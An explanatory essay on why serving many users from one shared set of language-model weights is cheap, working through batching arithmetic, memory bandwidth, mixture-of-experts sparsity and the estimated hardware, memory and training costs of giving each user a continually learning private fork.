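# Batched inference, continual learning and the number of deployed AI systems

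## What is the argument, and what must one know to follow it?

Two nurses who trained together and then spend a year on different wards end that year knowing different things, because each learns with their own brain. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, doesn't learn separately for each user in this way. Its developer trains it, then stops changing it and serves that same model to everybody. When a lawyer and a schoolchild question the model at the same moment, they are using the same network, and nothing they type changes it.

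Serving everyone with the same network is cheap because a data centre can generate text for hundreds or thousands of people in one operation, which engineers call batching. If a network learned separately for each user, the data centre could not batch users together, and on present-day chips each word might cost a hundred times more, or even more than that. This difference in cost supports the prediction that for some time there will be few distinct networks, each serving many people at once. Whether the prediction holds depends partly on how chips read memory and partly on what a model would have to change to learn.

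### How one model serves many people

A neural network consists mostly of numbers called weights, each of which controls how strongly one unit of the network influences another. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the network does something useful. *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 explainer from the news site Transformer, gives an estimate of a trillion weights for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. That is too many to fit in the small, fast memory beside a chip's arithmetic units, so the chip stores them in larger memory and moves them to the arithmetic units whenever it needs them. An instance is one running session of a model, and thousands of instances can use the same weights.

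A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first reads the prompt, which is the user's question and any documents or earlier conversation that come with it. Because all of these tokens already exist, the chip can process them side by side and use each weight many times once it has fetched it. The model then writes its reply one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Engineers call this stage decoding. For every new token, the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again, or at least the ones that token needs.

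The bottleneck is fetching the model's weights from memory. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that a chip can move from memory to its arithmetic units, has grown more slowly than the speed of arithmetic. A current AI chip could do hundreds of calculations in the time it takes to fetch one weight. If only one person is using the model, the chip does one small calculation with each weight and then sits idle until the next one arrives.

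Batching fills the idle time by fetching each weight once and applying it to many conversations, since they all need the same weights. The developer guide *Inference / Batching* gives an example in which reading the weights takes the same time for 32 conversations as for one, but yields 32 tokens. The number of sequences that advance together is the batch size. Early serving systems held back the short replies in a batch until the longest had finished, while current ones let requests join and leave at every token. With larger batches, the chip produces more text in total, but each user generally waits longer between tokens. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI chips, describes this as the basic trade-off of serving.

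Conversations in a batch share the model's weights, but each has its own KV cache, which stores intermediate results (called keys and values) for every token the model has read or written so far. The model rereads this cache each time it produces another token. Anything specific to a user's session today is therefore already stored outside the weights, in memory that the chip reads for that user alone.

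### What continual learning means

The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as the ability of a system to keep improving throughout its existence, as people do. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) instead describes it as increasing competence as the world changes, which covers both new kinds of task and familiar tasks whose facts have gone out of date. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a gain counts as learning only if it survives delay and interference, stays open to revision when the world changes, and carries over to situations beyond the remembered episode. A chatbot that recalls the name of a user's dog has stored a fact, but by this standard that alone does not show that it has learned. All three definitions involve lasting improvement from experience after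 a model's release.

Today's models do little continual learning, mainly for reasons other than the cost of serving them. Networks that train on something new tend to overwrite what they learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This problem is less severe than it used to be. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* collects evidence that large networks with broad initial training forget much less than small ones. Manipulation is another obstacle, since a model that learned from every conversation would also learn from people trying to corrupt it. Even systems that only keep notes have trouble. *Continual Learning Bench*, a June 2026 test of AI agents in six domains, found that accumulated notes frequently made performance worse, because the agents drew false generalisations from them or relied on outdated beliefs. It therefore treats continual learning as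 an open problem.

Researchers disagree about how close continual learning is to being solved. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. It also reports the doubts of Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on the subject and sees several basic problems that nobody knows how to address. The argument about batching mostly concerns what would happen after a method worked, when the expense of changing weights often, or differently for different users, would become a separate practical limit.

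A deployed model could learn by four routes:

- The developer could keep a fork for each user, meaning a full copy of the weights that then changes through its own training.
- The developer could leave the shared weights frozen and give each user an adapter, a small set of extra trained weights, most often of the kind called LoRA (low-rank adaptation).
- The model could keep its experience outside the weights, as notes, documents or long conversation histories that it rereads when it needs them.
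- The developer could use pooled learning, which means training one shared model on the experience of all its users and then serving the updated version to everyone.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort kinds of continual learning by where the change is stored: in the context of a single session, in an external store that lasts between sessions, or in the system's own parameters. A developer can run the last two kinds separately for each user or pool them in one model. The paper excludes occasional retraining and new version releases because it defines a continually learning system as one that adapts by itself. The cost of serving depends on how much of the data a chip reads for each token belongs to one user alone. If each user has a fork, meaning a separate copy of the whole model, all of it does. Pooled learning adds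 no private data to what today's systems already read, while adapters and notes add some, and the amount varies widely.

The argument therefore depends largely on whether the cheaper methods are good enough. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks that notes are not. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026) imagines a line of students who have never touched a saxophone. Each one tries to play, writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to the next. Patel argues that however long the line, no text would let the next student play well at the first attempt, because at some point the experience has to go into the brain. The analogy is persuasive for physical skills. It is weaker for office work, much of which people hand over in writing, and a language model starts with far more relevant background than a beginner with an instrument. Nathan Lambert of the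 Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, disagrees with Patel and thinks developers need only keep scaling up existing systems to get something indistinguishable from human learning.

### The argument in five steps

1. Serving a model is cheap because its users share one set of weights. This is arithmetic. Anyone who knows a chip's speed and memory bandwidth can work out what one read of the weights costs and divide it by the number of conversations that use it.
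2. Learning that changes the weights separately for each user ends the sharing. For a full fork this is arithmetic too, since a weight that differs between two users is of no use to both. Whether useful learning requires a fork is a research question that arithmetic cannot answer.
3. Companies have built their chips, their serving software and the models themselves around sharing. This is engineering, and anyone can check it against existing products. Baseten, a company that sells model serving, observes that the standard ways of speeding up a model all assume that its weights stay the same.
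4. Hardware that could run a separate network for each user at low cost is coming slowly. This is a forecast about laboratories and factories.
5. Deployed AI will therefore consist, for some time, of few networks with many instances. This is a forecast as well, and it inherits the uncertainty of the steps before it.

Someone could accept every cost in the list and still reject the conclusion. A hundredfold cost penalty is decisive for a free chatbot, but it may not be for a firm that compares the price of an AI worker with a salary, particularly if the price per token keeps falling. Existing chips are also a weaker constraint than they seem, because chip makers build for the demand they expect and would have reason to change their designs if customers began to pay for models that learn separately.

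The word "few" also needs care. The cost of a fork depends on how many conversations run on it at once, whether they come from the general public or from one employer's staff and software agents. An organisation with enough traffic can fill its own batches. So although individuals can't have cheap forks, each large company could have its own, which might mean thousands of networks instead of a handful. Adapters, which are small trained additions to a frozen model, make the count even less clear. If a million people each have an adapter for the same model, one could describe the result as one system or as a million, and the better description depends on how much the adapters change what the model does.

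### Where the argument came from

A version of the arithmetic is more than ten years old. In 2015 Jacob Cannell published the essay "The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine", which held that most of the brain is general-purpose learning machinery. In the discussion below it, a reader asked how many graphics chips would match a human brain. Cannell answered with a formula, which in slightly fuller notation is

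B × C = M × F × N

Here C is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, and B is the fraction of that capacity the software uses. M is the number of instances running at once, F is the number of times each instance updates per second, and N is the number of connections in the network, which corresponds to its number of weights. The right-hand side is the useful work done per second, assuming each connection takes one operation per update.

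Cannell argued that B depends on M. On the chips of the time, B came close to 1 only with about 100 instances. A chip capable of a trillion operations per second could run 100 instances of a network with a billion connections, each updating 10 times per second, which used the full trillion operations. With one instance, the same chip could run only about 50 updates per second. That was five times as fast as each of the hundred instances, but the chip performed only 50 billion operations per second, so B fell to 0.05.

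Cannell concluded from this that if human-level AI came out of a five-year research programme costing about $100 billion, the programme's hardware could run roughly a million such AIs. Cannell expected instances on the same network to learn in parallel, each benefiting from the others' experience. Because of this pooled learning, sharing a network did not conflict with learning in this early version of the argument.

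Ege Erdil applied the same argument to large language models in 2023, using an example in which Nvidia's H100 chip does arithmetic about a thousand times faster than it accesses memory. Erdil focused on the market. If a person running a large model alone might pay a thousand times what a central provider charges, then running AI has economies of scale, as training does, and a few providers might come to dominate. Erdil also noted that the human brain runs one mind at a useful speed without batching, and left open whether engineers could cheaply remove the imbalance between arithmetic and memory in chips.

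Patel brought the two subjects together in August 2026, in the last of the Dwarkesh Podcast essay's eight predictions. He drew on a lecture that the chip designer Reiner Pope had given on the podcast that April. Patel put the efficient batch size for DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, above 2,400 sequences, compared with earlier figures of 100 from Cannell and about 1,000 from Erdil. The three figures are for different chips and different kinds of network, so they don't show a clear trend, but there is no sign in them that the need for large batches is going away.

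Patel concludes that personalised weights would favour big organisations, which have enough traffic to serve their own forks efficiently. He limits this conclusion to cases where what a model learns about a company does not fit in an adapter and requires changes to the full weights. Earlier in the same essay, Patel predicts that AI minds, of which fewer than five are prominent today, will become more diverse as they learn from different experience. The two predictions are compatible if most of the new minds belong to companies and few to individuals.

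## Why is it cheaper to serve many users from one set of weights?

Reiner Pope explained the saving from batching with a short calculation in an April 2026 lecture on the Dwarkesh Podcast, titled *Reiner Pope*. Pope runs the chip start-up MatX and previously worked on Google's AI chips. The calculation compares the time the chips need to do the arithmetic for one decoding step with the time they need to read the data for that step from memory. Chips can do both at once, so the step takes at least as long as the slower of the two.

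### The cost of a decoding step

Many of today's large models are mixture-of-experts models. In most of their layers, the bulk of the weights belong to separate blocks called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few experts for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. The arithmetic for each token therefore depends on the 37 billion, but serving a large batch means reading almost all 671 billion from memory, because different tokens go to different experts.

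The calculation uses these quantities:

- B is the batch size.
- A is the number of weights that one token uses, and N is the total number of weights.
- C is the number of weights the chips can apply per second, where applying a weight means one multiplication and one addition.
- W is the number of weights the chips can read from memory per second.
- K is the size of one user's KV cache, counted in weights.

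Then:

arithmetic time = B × A / C

memory time = (N + B × K) / W

step time = the larger of the two

Each user in the batch adds arithmetic and requires the chip to read that user's key-value cache from memory. The chip also has to read the model's weights, but that amount of reading is the same for one user as for thousands. The whole saving comes from sharing it across the batch.

A data centre pays for its chips by the hour, so the cost of a step is proportional to how long it takes. One step produces B tokens, and dividing by B gives the cost of each:

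cost per token ∝ the larger of A / C and N / (B × W) + K / W

With a batch of one, a single user bears the full cost of reading the weights. Doubling the batch halves each user's share. The cost per token therefore falls steeply at first, then flattens as that share becomes small compared with the cost of each user's own arithmetic and cache reading. Patel asked whether a company could sell a cheaper "slow mode" to people willing to wait minutes for a reply. He concluded from Pope's cost curve that it would not help much, because a bigger batch does not spread the cost of reading each user's cache. Pope added that the arithmetic is also separate for each user.

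### How large the batch has to be

The curve flattens at about the point where reading the weights takes as long as the arithmetic. If one leaves the KV cache aside, this happens when

N / W = B × A / C, or B = (C / W) × (N / A)

The first factor, C / W, is the compute-to-bandwidth ratio, or how much arithmetic a chip can do in the time it takes to read one weight. Pope puts it at around 300 for most GPUs and says it has stayed fairly stable across chip generations. The second factor, N / A, is the model's sparsity. The efficient batch size is therefore about 300 times the sparsity, and a bigger model needs a bigger batch only if it is sparser.

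Shao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Expert Execution in Disaggregated LLM Serving*, get almost the same ratio from the specifications of Nvidia's H100. That chip can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or 591 operations for each byte read. An 8-bit weight occupies one byte and takes two operations per token, so about 295 tokens have to share each reading to use the chip's full arithmetic capacity. Nvidia's H20 has slightly more bandwidth than the H100 but far less arithmetic capacity, so it needs only 37 tokens per reading.

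Pope said that DeepSeek-V3 activates 32 of its 256 experts, which gives a sparsity of 8 and a batch size of 2,400, the figure Patel later used. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives different numbers. The router picks 8 of the 256 experts for each token, and one additional shared expert serves every token. With 37 billion of the 671 billion weights in use, the sparsity is about 18 and the efficient batch size is about 5,400, more than twice Pope's figure. The 32 may have been a slip, since 256 divided by 8 is 32. Earlier in the lecture, Pope said the model had 37 billion active weights and 700 billion in total, which would have led to roughly the right answer.

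Even 5,400 is an average over two kinds of weights. Every token passes through the attention layers and the shared expert, so about 300 sequences are enough to keep the chips busy there. Each of the other experts receives one token in 32 on average, so the batch needs about 9,450 sequences for each of them to receive 295 tokens. Shao and colleagues calculate the same batch size for other models that use 8 of 256 experts.

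Newer models from the same developer are sparser. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a Pro version with 1.6 trillion weights, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a smaller model that is even sparser. At a ratio of 300, both models have efficient batch sizes close to 10,000.

| Model | Total weights (billions) | Weights used per token (billions) | Sparsity | Efficient batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
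| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 37 | 18 | 5,400 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 | 49 | 33 | 9,800 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 | 16 | 35 | 10,400 |

Pope says companies usually use batches two or three times the calculated size, because real systems are less efficient than the formula assumes. DeepSeek's published figures are of the right order of magnitude. Its 2024 report describes a decoding system of 320 GPUs with one expert on each. An expert usually handled no more than 256 tokens per step, and memory access was still the bottleneck. If the load were spread evenly across experts, 256 tokens per expert would mean a batch of about 8,200 tokens.

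DeepSeek later used units of 144 H800 chips, each producing about 1,850 tokens per second, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* reports an average output speed of 20 to 22 tokens per second, presumably for each user. Dividing a unit's total output by that speed gives about 12,700 replies in progress at once. Each reading of the weights may have served only half of those replies, because DeepSeek was exploring a technique that splits a batch into two halves and alternates between them.

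### What one user alone would pay

Ege Erdil's 2023 post, *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference*, works through an example with one user and a hypothetical model that has 1.6 trillion one-byte weights and uses all of them for every token. Storing the weights takes at least 20 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. One token takes 3.2 trillion operations, which the 20 chips together can do in about 0.05 milliseconds. But their combined memory bandwidth is 60 terabytes per second, so reading the weights takes about 27 milliseconds. The arithmetic units therefore do useful work about 0.2% of the time.

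A hundred users would raise this to about 20%, since the chips would do a hundred times as much arithmetic each time they read the weights. Erdil assumes that reasonable utilisation takes 1,000 simultaneous users, because the chip can do about 1,000 operations for every byte it reads. This is probably too many, since each weight needs two operations and Erdil's times therefore imply about 500 users. With the lower arithmetic speed that Shao and colleagues use for the H100, the number falls to 295.

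Erdil calculated that a provider needs at least 144,000 customers to have 1,000 using its service at once, if each customer uses it for 10 minutes a day (one 144th of the day). Erdil thought the provider might need closer to a million to keep the service fast and well used around the clock.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the same number of weights as Erdil's hypothetical model, but its sparsity raises the efficient batch to about 9,800. If each customer again uses the model for 10 minutes a day, filling that batch would take 1.4 million customers, before allowing for quiet hours. The true number could be higher, because people spend much of a chat reading and typing while the server generates nothing for them. Software agents lower the number, since one customer might run dozens of them all day.

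Pope and Erdil both estimate that serving a model without batching can cost up to a thousand times as much. For a model that uses all its weights, the formula gives a smaller penalty of about 300 times. The penalty is also about 300 times for a mixture-of-experts model if all the chips can share the work of reading the few experts that a single user's token requires. Reading and arithmetic then both depend on the active weights, A, so the sparsity cancels out. If each expert is on its own chip, the user pays for all the chips while most of them are idle, and the penalty can rise towards 300 times the sparsity. A thousand is therefore plausible for a large model, depending on how engineers distribute it across chips.

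### How servers fill a batch and what speed costs

Requests arrive at different times, so a server runs batches on a schedule instead of waiting for 5,400 users. Pope compares this to a railway line on which a train leaves every 20 milliseconds, full or not. A request that just misses one batch waits about 20 milliseconds for the next, which takes another 20 to run, so its first step ends within about 40 milliseconds. The interval is roughly the time a chip needs to read its whole memory once. Nvidia's Rubin chips, for example, have 288 gigabytes of memory and can read about 20 terabytes per second, so a full read takes about 15 milliseconds. Waiting longer has little benefit, since the chip would only have time to read the same data twice.

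Random arrivals matter little at this scale. If users act independently, the standard deviation of the number active at any moment is roughly the square root of the average, so a service that averages 5,400 active conversations will usually be within about 150 of that, or two standard deviations. The difference in demand between day and night is a much bigger problem for a provider.

Requests can arrive at random times without causing much delay. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) sent 200 requests at random times to one chip running Qwen3-8B, a small model that uses all its weights for every token. When the average arrival rate rose from 4 to 64 requests per second, the median wait for the first token rose only from 67 to 84 milliseconds, and the 99th-percentile wait rose from 80 to 124 milliseconds.

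At the highest rate, the server completed only 31 requests per second, fewer than arrived. This shortfall probably comes from waiting for the last replies in a short test, so it is weak evidence about the server's capacity. Every run, whatever its rate, lasted about three seconds longer than the arrivals alone would take, which is about how long this model needed for a 128-token reply in another of Verma's tests.

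Pope also expressed the necessary traffic in tokens. A batch of 2,000 sequences, each generating 64 tokens per second, produces 128,000 tokens per second, about a thousandth of the worldwide traffic that Pope remembered Google announcing for Gemini. A batch of 5,400 raises the requirement to about 350,000 tokens per second, still well under 1% of that traffic. A company therefore needs a substantial business to run one copy of a model efficiently, but nothing close to a global monopoly.

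Providers can also run smaller batches. Each step then involves less arithmetic and less cache reading, so every user gets tokens faster, though the time needed to read the weights limits the gain. In one configuration in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026), raising each user's speed about tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens per second, cut each GPU's output by about 97%, from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. Companies already sell this choice. Patel described coding products whose fast mode costs six times as much and generates text 2.5 times as fast.

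### What tests have measured

Verma also measured the effect of batch size directly, using Qwen3-8B on one H100 with all requests available from the start. The costs include only chip rental, at an assumed $4 an hour.

| Batching policy | Tokens per second | Gain over a batch of one | Cost per million output tokens | Latency (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sequence | 139.6 | 1 | $7.96 | 1.83 |
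| 8 sequences | 947 | 6.8 | $1.17 | 1.92 |
| 32 sequences | 3,377 | 24 | $0.329 | 2.13 |
| 128 sequences | 10,230 | 73 | $0.109 | 2.82 |
| Continuous batching | 17,686 | 126.7 | $0.063 | 6.54 |

These results follow the pattern the formula predicts. Moving from one sequence to 128 increased output 73-fold, while latency rose by about half. Continuous batching, in which requests join and leave at every token, produced the largest gain, 126.7-fold. The formula gives a maximum gain of about 295-fold for a model that uses all its weights on an H100, so continuous batching achieved a little under half of the maximum.

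*Where Activation Sparsity and KV-Cache Sparsity Cross in LLM Decoding* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Llama-3.1-8B, another small model. Processing 64 sequences at once instead of one multiplied total output by 22 to 25 on three different GPUs, while the time per token for each sequence grew less than threefold.

Any such ratio depends heavily on the baseline. In another of Verma's tests, the same model on the same type of chip produced 24.1 tokens per second when a standard software library handled one request at a time, and 13,392.5 with a dedicated serving system. The second figure is 556 times the first, but much of the difference comes from better software. The figure of 126.7 is a fairer measure of batching because the serving system stayed the same.

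For a large model, the best public figures come from *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026). On Nvidia's GB300 system, they tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro with up to 16,384 simultaneous requests in early runs and 21,504 in a later one. The larger number is about twice the efficient batch size from the formula, in line with Pope's rule of thumb, although some of those requests may still have been waiting for the system to process their prompts. At 50 tokens per second for each user, they reported a cost of $0.156 per million output tokens.

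Verma's single user of Qwen3-8B paid about 50 times as much per token, for a model with 1/200 as many weights. The comparison is rough, because the GB300 is a newer chip and SemiAnalysis estimates the cost of owning and running the hardware in its own way. Even so, it suggests that sharing can more than offset the added cost of a much larger model.

### Why measured gains differ from the formula

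The formula ignores the size of a chip's memory. When Verma loaded the somewhat larger Qwen3-14B onto one H100, the remaining memory could hold 245,088 tokens of KV cache, enough for 119 conversations of 2,048 tokens each or 7 of 32,768. Both are far below 295, so the memory would fill up long before the arithmetic units were fully occupied. Large providers ease this limit by spreading one copy of the weights over many chips, which leaves more of each chip's memory free for caches.

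With enough memory for a large batch, the chips read more data from the caches than from the weights. *RoofLang* (2026) models DeepSeek-V4-Pro served on 64 GB300 chips, with conversations of about 64,000 tokens and a batch of 32,768. Each token's share of the weight reading is about 26 megabytes, while reading its conversation's cache adds about 59 megabytes. A larger batch could reduce only the weight share. With conversations of a million tokens, the same chips would have room for only 2,048 sequences.

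In mixture-of-experts models, the gain from batching also starts later than the formula suggests. *FORGE* (2026) points out that when a model uses 8 of 256 experts for each token, a batch of 32 tokens gives each expert an average of one token. At that size, there is still almost no sharing. Shao and colleagues counted how many different experts real batches used in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a small mixture-of-experts model. One sequence used 8 experts in each layer, and 64 sequences used about 169. The chips read 21 times as many expert weights to serve 64 times as many users, so the amount read per token fell only threefold. In a model that uses all its weights for every token, it would have fallen 64-fold.

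The router does not spread tokens evenly either. In one of Shao and colleagues' tests, the average expert received four tokens per step and the busiest received 39, so chips with less work had to wait for the busiest one. *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with Tarragon* (2026) found that when another Qwen model processed a batch of 821 tokens, the vast majority of the experts' batches had fewer than 200 tokens. Nvidia's older A100 chip becomes efficient only at batches of about 256 to 512 tokens.

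*BatchGen* (Xu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studied offline jobs, in which a customer submits a large set of prompts and waits for all the results. Even with enormous numbers of sequences, uneven work among the experts left GPUs underused by around 50%. Long replies wasted more GPU time. In a production record for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, 95% of outputs had at most 4,196 tokens, but the longest had 38,631, and many GPUs stood idle while the last few replies finished. The paper's system lets sequences pause, regroup and move between chips, and it finished such jobs up to 2.3 times as fast. A chatbot service loses less time to long replies, because new users take the places of those who have finished.

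Moving data between chips takes time too. In a mixture-of-experts model, any chip may have to send a token to any other. Pope estimates that links between racks of chips are about eight times slower than links within a rack. Splitting an expert layer across two racks can therefore make the network the bottleneck, whatever the batch size.

These effects mostly make large batches less efficient than the formula predicts. Small batches also run slower than predicted, for a different reason, and this makes the measured gain from batching larger. SemiAnalysis calculates that eight of Nvidia's B200 chips have enough bandwidth to generate 3,047 tokens per second for a single user of GLM-5, a mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion weights. Real systems fall far short of this because a GPU normally runs thousands of small programs one after another, and starting and coordinating them takes time.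 *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (2026) likewise found that the number of bytes read did not fully explain GPU time at a batch size of one.

A program called TileRT avoids much of this overhead by combining the whole decoding process into one continuously running program. In SemiAnalysis' tests, it reached about 500 tokens per second for one user, running a version of GLM-5 that stores each weight in 8 bits and so has about twice as much data to read. Xiaomi and the Chinese developer Z.ai already sell high-speed services that use TileRT. As of August 2026, each server running it generated text for one request at a time, so some customers will pay for a batch of one to get the speed.

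## What would it cost to give every user a model that changes its own weights?

A private fork changes one term in the cost formula, the batch size B. B now counts only the sequences that one user is running, rather than those of everyone online, so it is one for a person chatting with a model.

### The efficient batch and the price of being alone

The efficient batch size is the number of sequences needed to keep the arithmetic units busy, about 300 times the sparsity. The penalty for running alone is how many times more a lone user pays per token than someone who shares such a batch. The two numbers are equal for a model that uses all its weights for every token, but the penalty can be far smaller than the efficient batch size for a mixture-of-experts model.

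DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an efficient batch size of about 9,800. In a batch of that size, each token costs A / C, the time the chips need for its arithmetic. A lone user's token costs the time it takes to read the weights, but only the active ones, because nobody else is asking for the other experts. If engineers slice every expert across all the chips, each chip reads its own slice at the same time as the rest, and the step takes A / W. Then:

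penalty = (A / W) ÷ (A / C) = C / W ≈ 300

The sparsity has cancelled out. It comes back if each expert sits whole on its own chip. The chips with the chosen experts then read them while the others wait. A chip needs just as long to read its expert whether or not its neighbours are busy, so the step takes as long as if every chip had read its expert, which is N / W:

penalty = (N / W) ÷ (A / C) = (C / W) × (N / A) ≈ 300 × sparsity

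For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that is 9,800. The user pays for the idle chips because they hold the rest of the user's fork, which may be needed for the next token and is of no use to anyone else.

The first layout makes more sense for a private fork. But slicing has limits, because the chips have to exchange results within every layer, and with enough chips the exchanges take longer than reading the weights. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) therefore includes network delays, along with arithmetic and memory bandwidth, when modelling how fast a server can generate text at a given cost.

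### Where the estimates of 100 and 1,000 come from

In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel puts the efficient batch size for DeepSeek V3 above 2,400 and says that an individual at a batch size of one "might suffer a 100x+ compute efficiency penalty". The two figures are consistent because the first is a batch size, not the penalty. Dividing 2,400 by the sparsity of 8 that Pope used gives 300, and "100x+" is a cautious version of that.

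The penalty of 300 assumes that the shared service uses all of its arithmetic capacity, which no real service does. If it uses a fraction u, the penalty falls to about 300 × u, or 100 at a third of capacity. In one of Erdil's 2025 examples, a provider serves Llama 3 70B, a model that uses all its weights, at 15% of the hardware's arithmetic capacity. A lone user who got the full memory bandwidth of the same machine would pay about 44 times as much per token. Lone users rarely get the full bandwidth either, which pushes the figure back up. Verma's measured gain of 127 from continuous batching reflects both the shared service's unused arithmetic capacity and the lone user's unused bandwidth.

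*Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* overstates the penalty for its example model with the figure of a "thousand times". That model uses all its weights, so its penalty is closer to 300 times. The larger figure better fits a mixture-of-experts model with a poor layout, or a user who needs a large fork but doesn't use its full speed.

### Holding a fork ready

The formula counts only the time when the model is generating text. A fork also takes up memory, which someone has to pay for even while the user is reading, typing or asleep.

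In *FlashBoot*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on four Nvidia GB300 chips. The model's file is 805 gigabytes, or about half a byte per weight. The loaded model filled 217 gigabytes on each chip, three quarters of the chip's memory, so a second fork would not fit on the same chips. A rack of 72 chips could hold 18 forks. At $4 per chip per hour, the price Verma assumed for the older H100, each fork would cost $16 an hour. Pope used about $2 in the Dwarkesh Podcast lecture, which would halve every hardware cost below.

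The four chips can read the 25 gigabytes of active weights about 1,300 times per second, which limits a lone user to about 1,300 tokens per second. TileRT, the program that serves one request at a time, reached roughly a third of the corresponding limit with GLM-5. If the fork also reached a third, it would generate about 430 tokens per second and cost $10 per million tokens. The shared model cost $0.156 per million in SemiAnalysis' test, so the fork would cost 66 times as much. If the fork generated only 50 tokens per second, the speed in that test, it would cost $89 per million, or 570 times as much as the shared model.

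Part of the higher price pays for speed. In SemiAnalysis's test of a shared model, running it ten times as fast made each token about 30 times as expensive. A fork at 430 tokens per second costs perhaps twice as much as a fast shared service like that. Customers of the TileRT services already have a server to themselves while it answers them, so private weights would not raise the cost of generating their tokens, though they would add the costs of loading and waiting.

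Those costs can be much larger than the cost of generation. Suppose a user needs ten minutes of generation a day. The chips cost $2.67 for those ten minutes, but $384 if the provider keeps the fork loaded for all 24 hours. The shared service would produce the same 260,000 tokens for about four cents.

Unloading the fork between visits avoids most of the waste, but the user must wait for it to load again. Zhu and colleagues found that standard software took 45 to 67 seconds to load DeepSeek-V4-Pro, even when the weights were already in the server's ordinary memory. The connection could have carried them in about 1.2 seconds, but the software handled tens of thousands of blocks of weights separately, and this overhead took up more than 97% of the loading time. If each load took a minute, loading the fork for ten visits a day would cost as much as the user's ten minutes of generation.

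*FlashBoot* packs a model's weights into one continuous block, and can then copy the model between machines in a rack in about 0.3 seconds. That speed doesn't apply to a returning user's private fork, because the method copies from a machine that already has the same weights loaded. The fork has to be loaded from ordinary memory or a disk. The packing is also done in advance, once for each version of a model, so a fork that learns overnight would need to be repacked every morning.

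Providers can send a request for a shared model to any machine with room for it, but a request to a fork has to go to the machine that holds that fork, even if others are free. If that machine fails, the user waits for another to load the weights. Each fork also needs enough chips for its own peak demand, whereas peaks would mostly average out in a shared service.

Every update to a model's weights creates more work before anyone can use the new version. Serving software often stores weights in fewer bits than training does, and some layers tolerate this better than others. It may also rely on a small helper model that has to match the main one. Baseten notes that not every new version passes the checks for these techniques, and that under continual learning, failures become an hourly problem rather than a quarterly one. Engineers can investigate a shared model's failures by hand, but with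 a million forks, software would have to find and fix nearly all of them.

### What the learning itself costs

*Dynamic Evaluation* traces the idea of training a model while it is in use to a 2010 paper by Mikolov and colleagues. Their network predicted each piece of text and then updated its weights on that text. The technique later became less popular, in part because companies moved to cloud services and prioritized throughput over quality.

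Generating a token takes about two operations for each active weight. Learning from a token takes about six: two for the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, and four for the backward pass, which calculates how each weight contributed to the error. The text to learn from already exists, so chips can process thousands of tokens in parallel, as they do with a prompt. If generating a token in a full batch takes one unit of chip time, generating one for a lone user takes about 300 units and learning from it later takes 3. The arithmetic of learning therefore adds about 1% to the cost of serving a lone user.

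Memory is the larger cost. The usual training methods, known as the Adam family, keep two running averages for every weight to decide how far to move it. A common arrangement stores 16 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight itself, 2 for its gradient (the output of the backward pass), 4 for a high-precision copy and 8 for the two averages. The high-precision copy is necessary because a half-byte weight can take only 16 values, so rounding would erase most small changes.

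For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 16 bytes per weight comes to 25.6 terabytes, 32 times the size of the file that Zhu and colleagues loaded. Holding that much takes at least 89 GB300 chips, more than a full rack. The backward pass also needs the activations, which are the intermediate results of the forward pass. The chips can either store these, which takes more memory, or recompute them, which adds about a third to the arithmetic. A reasonable minimum would be a group of 96 chips, which costs $384 an hour, unless the developer uses a training method that needs less memory.

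The cost therefore depends mostly on how often the fork learns. A nightly update on the user's 260,000 tokens would take the 96 chips about a second of arithmetic. Even if moving the data made it take ten seconds, the update would cost about a dollar, and the same chips could then train someone else's fork. Learning during the ten-minute conversation would occupy all 96 chips throughout and cost $64. Each update also has to read and rewrite the precise weights and running averages, however few tokens it learns from. If training and conversation share the same chips, the provider has to either make the user wait or keep using older weights.

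Storage adds a monthly cost whether or not the model is used. At an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month, storing the 805-gigabyte file costs $16 a month. Keeping the high-precision copy adds $128 a month, and keeping the running averages adds another $256. A provider could discard the averages after each session and rebuild them later, but the first updates would be less reliable.

*Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation* (Rannen-Triki, Bornschein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) tested language models that keep learning during use. The models had between 150 million and 1 billion weights and processed 100 old books in a row, 11.8 million tokens in total, usually in steps of 128 tokens. A frozen model had an average prediction error of 2.26 nats per token (a nat is a unit of information). Continuous learning reduced the error to 2.23, and resetting the weights at the start of each book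 reduced it to 2.20.

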